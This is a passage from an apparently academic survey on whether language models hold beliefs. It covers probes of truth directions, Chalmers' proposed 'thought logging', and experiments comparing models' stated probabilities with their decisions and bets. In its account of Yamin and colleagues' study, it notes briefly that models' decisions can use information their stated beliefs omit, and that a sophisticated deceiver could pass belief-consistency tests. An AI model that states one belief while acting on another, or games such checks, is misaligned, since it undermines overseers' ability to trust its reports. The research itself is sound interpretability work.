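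The probe's scores weakly predicted the model's behaviour on individual statements. The model stood by about 7 per cent of the false beliefs that scored one standard deviation below average, and 27 per cent of those that scored one standard deviation above. Nobody changed the scores directly to see whether the model then stood by its false beliefs more or less often, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe measures. The truth direction also shifted during Open Character Training. Its cosine with the old direction was only 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so the researchers had to train new probes to read the retrained models properly.

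### A log of everything a system thinks

If a model has a psychology, knowing which statements it marks as true would still leave most of it unknown. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a much more ambitious programme, whose long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the most important things an AI system believes, wants, intends and supposes.

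Chalmers argues that finding concepts inside a system isn't enough to show what it believes. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe one has happened or may be trying to cause one.

He also distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are currently active, from *dispositional* ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which you hold even while asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. The probes described above read activations, so at best they detect a belief while a statement is activating it. A complete log would also have to cover beliefs encoded in the weights, where Ramsey, Stich and Garon had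 failed to find separate beliefs even in a tiny network.

Chalmers allows the log to list "generalized propositional attitudes" instead of beliefs and desires. These include maps as well as sentences and don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This avoids an argument about whether AI systems have minds, but it makes a successful log weaker evidence that they have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

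He compares the programme to a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had restricted himself to facts about behaviour. Lewis's physical facts include Karl's behaviour as well as his brain, so even a complete solution wouldn't show that facts about the brain alone were enough.

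### What the inside can't settle

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that ChatGPT has beliefs, but they don't think we can discover this by looking inside it. They say we should start instead from the ordinary observation that it understands questions and answers them. They argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

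Cappelen and Dever argue that a model might reason its way to a conclusion without any internal step that looks like an inference. They imagine a speaker who puts sentences together using rough shortcuts, which gradually improve as other people correct her grammar. They say that she is following the rules of grammar, although nobody who examined her brain while she was speaking would find them there. A representationalist would probably reply that she only conforms to the rules. Still, it seems right that we could learn what she is doing from her mistakes and corrections and miss it in a brain scan.

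Their other argument is that the labels researchers give to parts of a network may not match what those parts represent. For example, researchers sometimes work out which picture most strongly activates a certain part of an image-recognition network. If it looks to them like a dog's snout, they may conclude that this part detects snouts. But the picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and something has to make it a picture *of a snout* for the network and not just for us. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

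That is a fair warning against reading content from a shape, including a fractal in a triangle. It has less force against experiments like the one by Emneby and colleagues, who found a state that looked right, then changed it and got roughly the predictions that a different belief state should produce. But this reply relies on the network's predictions, which are behaviour, and behaviour is largely what Cappelen and Dever wanted us to start with.

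Friedman and Duede's more specific objection is that people can *accept* something without believing it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent and build her defence on it while having no idea whether it is true. Like a belief, what she accepts has to be fairly coherent, affects many topics and guides what she says. A state in a language model could therefore do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still be only an acceptance.

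Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. What a barrister accepts in court depends on what is at stake, and she will drop it when she goes home, but her beliefs change only if she gets new evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are much too coarse to detect this difference, and that we need to observe how a model behaves in many different settings.

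The role-play experiment supports them up to a point. A model that speaks as Darwin and backs down at the first question seems more to be accepting a claim for the sake of a performance than believing it, and this showed mainly when the model was challenged. But the challenge mentions experts who disagree, so a model that backs down might be responding to evidence or just being agreeable. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the evidence while keeping the social pressure the same, and vary the stakes while keeping the evidence the same.

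Researchers could also record the model's activations each time they change the stakes. If the model's statements changed with the stakes but the probe's score stayed the same, the score would be a better candidate for the model's belief than any of its statements. So the need for varied behaviour isn't a reason to stop examining the model's internal states. Friedman and Duede think designing the right data for such a probe would be a research project in itself.

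Goldstein and Levinstein rely on internal evidence more than either pair of critics does, and they think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they couldn't tell from the evidence they reviewed whether language models have such dispositions.

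## Predicting language models from their beliefs, 2023–2026

Interpretationists think we can find out whether a language model has beliefs by checking how well attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does, without looking inside the model. In 2025, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to ChatGPT, keeping Dennett's assumption that a believer is rational.

### A professor called Lu

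If you tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to list Lu's features, it might say that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept that the model's training and weights fully explain this answer. But while nobody could use the weights to predict the answer, anyone can predict it by supposing that the model has some general beliefs about French history professors and believes Lu is one.

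They think an explanation is good if its predictions are accurate, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use, but we have no independent way to tell when an apple will want to fall. ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but attributing beliefs to it doesn't predict its mistakes, while describing it as a look-up table does.

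A model can have beliefs even if its answers are somewhat inconsistent. If it makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu contradicted one another badly enough, we would have no reason to attribute beliefs about Lu to it, and if this happened on every topic, it would have no beliefs at all. So the attribution can be wrong, although Lederman and Mahowald don't say how much inconsistency this would take.

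The rival view in their title comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can explain how a model's new sentences have meaning, but not how it can introduce new names. Suppose a model calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight", a name that no earlier text uses for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to someone by it, so they count such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. The evidence is fairly weak, since we could instead reject the standard theory or deny that the name refers to anyone.

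### Balzac's wedding and the chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. All the answers fitted Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married there. (On another trial it said Paris.)

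Frankish finds the model's desires much harder to identify. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, and Frankish can't see what need a language model would meet by informing or comforting anyone. He therefore attributes just one basic desire to it, to play the "chat game". The player has to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Similarly, a chess program wants only to play chess. Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", because they have many beliefs but only one basic desire.

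But Dennett's procedure also considers what a system is for. Companies train chatbots to help people, so by that standard a chatbot arguably ought to want to help. Both desires predict much the same replies. Frankish treats people differently because their words are connected with much else that they do. That contrast seems right for a chatbot that only writes text, but it is weaker for a model that can also run programs and send messages.

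In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. One of their examples is twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot in that role may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If we regenerate its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a test based on the same game, in which a model must secretly choose one item from a list and keep to it throughout the dialogue.

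An interpretationist can agree with Shanahan about this case. "It is thinking of a giraffe" is a poor attribution if the model is just as likely to reveal a zebra. But the model may still have a belief about Balzac's wedding, because the same attribution may predict its answers from one conversation to the next.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

A few well-chosen conversations can't show how often such predictions succeed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested them on nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

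- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a profile that includes age, weight and medical history;
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given what one of the other players has seen so far;
- whether one version of a social science survey experiment will produce a higher average result than another.

They asked sixteen questions about each case. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose among five ranges or five phrases, such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve set terms for the decision, and three of them went like this:

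- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Someone who gives the disease a probability of *p* and wants as many points as possible should take the bet when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. All three questions should therefore get the same answer. The other nine questions work the same way, with ratios of 2, 9 and 19 giving thresholds of 33.3, 10 and 5 per cent. Stating the points at stake largely settles what the model is supposed to want, whereas Ruth's neighbour had to guess what Ruth wanted when she took her umbrella.

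Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. It is between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model states varies randomly around *z*. For each decision *j*, the chance that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(yes to *j* | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), where β*ⱼ* > 0.

The logit of a probability *z* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Together, α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* determine where the model switches from no to yes, and β*ⱼ* determines how sharply it switches.

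Suppose that β is 2 and α is 2.77, the logarithm of 16. The odds of a yes are then 16 times the square of the odds of disease. If *z* is 0.2, the odds of disease are ¼, the square is 1/16, and the model is equally likely to say yes or no. It says yes 16 per cent of the time if *z* is 0.1, and 94 per cent of the time if *z* is 0.5. If β were 10 and the model were still equally likely to say yes or no at 0.2, it would have almost a fixed threshold there, and would say yes only about 0.03 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1.

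Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities separately for each model and domain, and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. In each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

### How one number could fit any behaviour

Smolin and Wilder warn that *z* could fit the answers without being anything like a belief. A single number can encode any behaviour if there is no restriction on the rule linking it to the answers.

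We can write the thirteen decisions about a patient as a string such as 1011001110100, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Putting "0." in front of the string makes it a binary fraction, *z*. The rule for each decision is to read the matching digit, so the third decision is yes if the third digit is 1. This *z* fits all thirteen decisions perfectly, but only because it is a list of them. Saying that the model believes in the disease to degree *z* would then tell us nothing beyond what the model did, which is an exact form of the emptiness objection.

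Requiring β*ⱼ* to be positive rules out this trick, because a higher *z* must then always make a yes more likely, whereas the third binary digit of *z* switches between 0 and 1 several times as *z* rises from 0 to 1. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns. But if the model answers yes to each question exactly when *z* is above that question's threshold, at most fourteen patterns are possible, because thirteen thresholds divide the range of *z* into at most fourteen parts. Smolin and Wilder's formula leaves room for chance, so other patterns can occur, but they should be rare if the model's answers switch sharply from no to yes as *z* rises.

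They also tried to predict answers to kinds of question that they hadn't used to estimate the formula. For this they used the same α and β for all the questions and included the threshold τ*ⱼ* that each question implies:

logit Pr(yes to *j* | *z*) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ*ⱼ*)].

Researchers could then estimate α and β from the questions about thresholds and costs and predict how the model would bet. Or they could estimate α and β from Werewolf and the survey experiments and predict the model's decisions about kidney patients.

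### More capable models fit better

Smolin and Wilder measured success mainly by concordance. For pairs of cases where the model said yes to one and no to the other, concordance is the proportion in which the formula gives the yes case a higher chance of a yes. Guessing would score 0.5. For the capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the formula explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. The fit was much weaker for the less capable models, and it generally improved with a model's score on an independent index of capability.

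Predictions for the capable models remained accurate when the wording, the domain or both were new, but predictions for the weaker models became considerably worse. Neither adding a second hidden number nor allowing more flexible curves that still had to rise with *z* made a detectable difference. We would expect a second number to help if some separate tendency, such as caution, had varied a lot from patient to patient.

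For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of a *z* inferred from many answers. It was less predictive for the weaker models, which also tended to be inconsistent between wordings. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that this might be risk aversion rather than a mistake. The difference was largely absent in the strongest models.

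The comparison may make some of the weaker models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which they couldn't read all sixteen of a model's answers. This left only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, but all of them for GPT-5.6 Terra.

### What a paper chart could do

A paper chart could add up points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure and convert the total into a probability of kidney disease. A clerk who followed it could answer all sixteen questions about a patient, and a single number would predict the answers almost perfectly, but nobody would say that the chart believes anything. The chart couldn't find a werewolf, though, and such a simple rule becomes less plausible as a system deals with more kinds of evidence and decisions. Bennett's unity condition requires this sort of variety, but Block's look-up machine could pass the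 test in every domain.

So the test doesn't identify the mechanism that produces the answers. The models also had to give their reasoning before answering. A capable model may have worked out a new probability each time and compared it with the threshold in the question. Sixteen separate calculations would agree well if the model reasoned about the patient in much the same way each time. The number *z* would then predict its answers even though no state representing *z* had existed before it started reasoning.

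Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. They suggest that their method can help researchers look for such states by specifying the behaviour a mechanism has to explain. For example, researchers could train a probe to read *z* from a model's activations, change the value it reads, and see whether all sixteen answers shift together.

### Betting against a forecast

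Other researchers have found much less coherence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model part of a patient's record, then the rest, and measured the probability it assigned to diabetes after each step. They also asked how likely the new information would be if the patient had diabetes, and how likely if not.

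Bayes' theorem determines what the second probability should be, given the model's other answers. Suppose a model's first answer is 20 per cent, and its other answers imply that the new measurements are six times as likely with diabetes as without it. The odds should rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, which is 60 per cent, so a second answer of 90 per cent would contradict the others. The average squared gap between the model's answer and the Bayesian result was 0.06 for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, which corresponds to typical gaps of roughly 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability given after seeing the whole record was a worse predictor of the diagnosis than the one given before.

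Pal and colleagues also asked the models questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own belief. If a model gives an event a 40 per cent chance and the market gives it 70, the model should bet against the event. No model chose the right side more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so not knowing how betting works doesn't explain their errors.

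A sensible person might revise her estimate after seeing the market's figure, but that doesn't excuse a bet on the wrong side. If the market's figure is 70 per cent and she moves from 40 to 60, she should still bet against the event.

The models mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about how to value money, so their bets were fairly consistent with one another, though not with the probabilities they had given. An interpretationist could say that the bets, not the stated probabilities, reveal what these models believe. To show that this is more than a way to save the belief attribution, she would have to show that the bets predict something else the models do.

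Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones. Perfect consistency would score +1 and the exact opposite −1. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when they read its confidence from its next-token probabilities, but +0.64 when they measured how often it repeated an answer. It is hard to call Llama incoherent on these questions without first deciding which of the two quantities, if either, is its confidence.

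### What the stated number leaves out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that language models stated with the medical decisions they made. The models were GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and the tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and children with a fever or persistent crying. A model gave the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

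Yamin and colleagues found signs, in all sixteen combinations of model and task, that models' decisions used information their stated probabilities left out. For example, if a model gives many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and the ones it diagnoses have the disease more often than the rest, it must have used information that the 30 per cent didn't reflect. The effect was mostly modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the other models.

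They also tested whether a model's choices shift steadily towards those that suit a sick patient as its stated probability that the patient is sick rises. The shift was clear in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six, the data were compatible with a shift but didn't establish it, and in one (Llama on fever) the choices shifted in the opposite direction.

These tests don't require knowing the model's preferences, but they do restrict them. If the preferences could be different for every patient, any decision would be rational, so Yamin and colleagues let the value of a decision depend only on the decision and whether the patient is ill. They prove that a model that passes both tests behaves just as some roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs would. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving it, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver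 could also pass.

The failures are less damaging than they may look. If a stated probability and a decision are both imperfect signs of one degree of belief, the decision will contain some information that the probability lacks, just as two thermometers usually give a better reading than one. Smolin and Wilder allowed for this by estimating *z* from many answers, and the decisions of the capable models then contained little further information about the truth.

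### Several kinds of coherence

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. A doctor may put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30 per cent and use that figure sensibly in all her decisions, yet revise it very badly when a test result arrives. She would count as coherent in Smolin and Wilder's experiment but not in the diabetes experiment by Pal and colleagues.

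Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models deviate from Bayes' theorem when they revise their probabilities. Some ways of giving models evidence led to revisions that followed the theorem almost perfectly, while others led to what looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often produced better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong in some way. Similarly, a doctor who overestimates how reliable a test is may do better with a rough rule than by applying Bayes' theorem correctly to her inaccurate figures. So a model that deviates from Bayes' theorem isn't always less successful, and may still be quite predictable.

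Someone can also act consistently on probabilities that don't fit together. If a patient is equally likely to be a smoker or not, and the chance of illness is 30 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for non-smokers, the overall chance has to be the average of the two, 20 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that language models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the data did. The models that were most consistent in their decisions didn't necessarily follow the rule more closely.

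Results also seem to depend on whether a model can reason first and whether its answers come from the same conversation. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities from separate conversations often break the basic rules of probability, but those that stronger models give within one conversation mostly follow them. The models were poor at revising probabilities in response to evidence when they did not reason. Pal and colleagues asked for a single-character answer in the diabetes experiment, whereas Smolin and Wilder let the models reason before every answer.

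The betting results are harder to reconcile. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models accepted bets at roughly the right odds, while the models in the Metaculus experiment often bet on the wrong side. The two studies had no model in common, the capable models in the later study were newer, and only the Metaculus bets involved a market price. Improvement over time is a plausible explanation, but nobody has shown it by running both tests on the same models.

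Evidence from other decisions is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is informative, but that they mostly keep answering even when a heavy penalty for mistakes makes it better to abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), by contrast, reports that models overestimated their chances of success at a task but chose fairly rationally given those estimates. An interpretationist can hold that a model has fairly definite degrees of belief about kidney patients but none about next year's news.

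*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question again, but that models given extra training on narrow material often do. Experiments that train a model to hold a strange belief therefore need to check that its answers are still consistent, because the training may have left it with no settled belief on the subject.

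### Whose belief is it?

When we say that GPT-5.6 Terra thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, it isn't obvious what holds that belief. The same weights serve many conversations at once, and in some of them the model may be playing a character, such as Darwin. David Chalmers discusses this problem in a 2025 manuscript, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Frankish denies that the believer is the abstract model, because abstract things can't cause anything. He settles for a physical copy of the model on a server, but allows that there may be a case for a believer that lasts only as long as one chat.

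Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, treat this as a question about which things, if any, are minds. They think the three strongest candidates are the *virtual instance* and two kinds of persona. The virtual instance is roughly the thing that carries on a single conversation. They argue that it is a candidate because the model's attention mechanism connects the stages of a conversation somewhat as memory connects the stages of a person's life. Personas are characters that a model can take on, and the candidates are a persona within one conversation and a persona of the model that can appear in many.

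Smolin and Wilder show how to measure part of this, though they don't try to settle it. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely a claim was to be true, such as that a certain player was a werewolf, but didn't ask for a number. For each case they collected five separate pieces of reasoning, then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. With thirty cases, this gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

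About half the variation in the model's answers to a single case was due to which piece of reasoning it had started from. Suppose two answers that follow one piece of reasoning are 10 and 20 per cent, and two that follow another are 20 and 30 per cent. The four answers average 20, and their average squared distance from 20 is 50. The averages for the two pieces of reasoning are 15 and 25. Each is 5 away from 20, a squared distance of 25, so the difference between the two pieces of reasoning accounts for half the variation.

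The figure leaves out differences between cases, so it doesn't mean that a model's answers in different conversations conflict on half of everything. A model may give 15 per cent in one conversation and 25 per cent in another, though both estimates indicate a fairly healthy patient. Smolin and Wilder could often predict a model's decisions in one conversation from probabilities it had stated in another about the same case. Predictions generally improved, sometimes substantially, when the probabilities and decisions came from the same piece of reasoning.

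An interpretationist can therefore attribute a belief to the model, a conversation or a persona, depending on which attribution is most useful for prediction. If a model says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv in nearly every conversation, we may as well attribute the belief to the model. If its own earlier messages have led it to suspect that a particular player is a werewolf, the belief belongs to that conversation. If it defends the luminiferous aether whenever it plays Darwin, but not otherwise, the persona is the better candidate. These attributions conflict only if there must be exactly one believer, and interpretationism gives no reason to think so.

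A belief that belongs to one conversation may also be less hidden than Ruth's expectation of the 8.52. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the conversations about a case used the same weights and evidence, and at first differed only in the reasoning the model had written. Anyone could read that reasoning, and could probably often guess from it whether the model was about to give a high or low probability.
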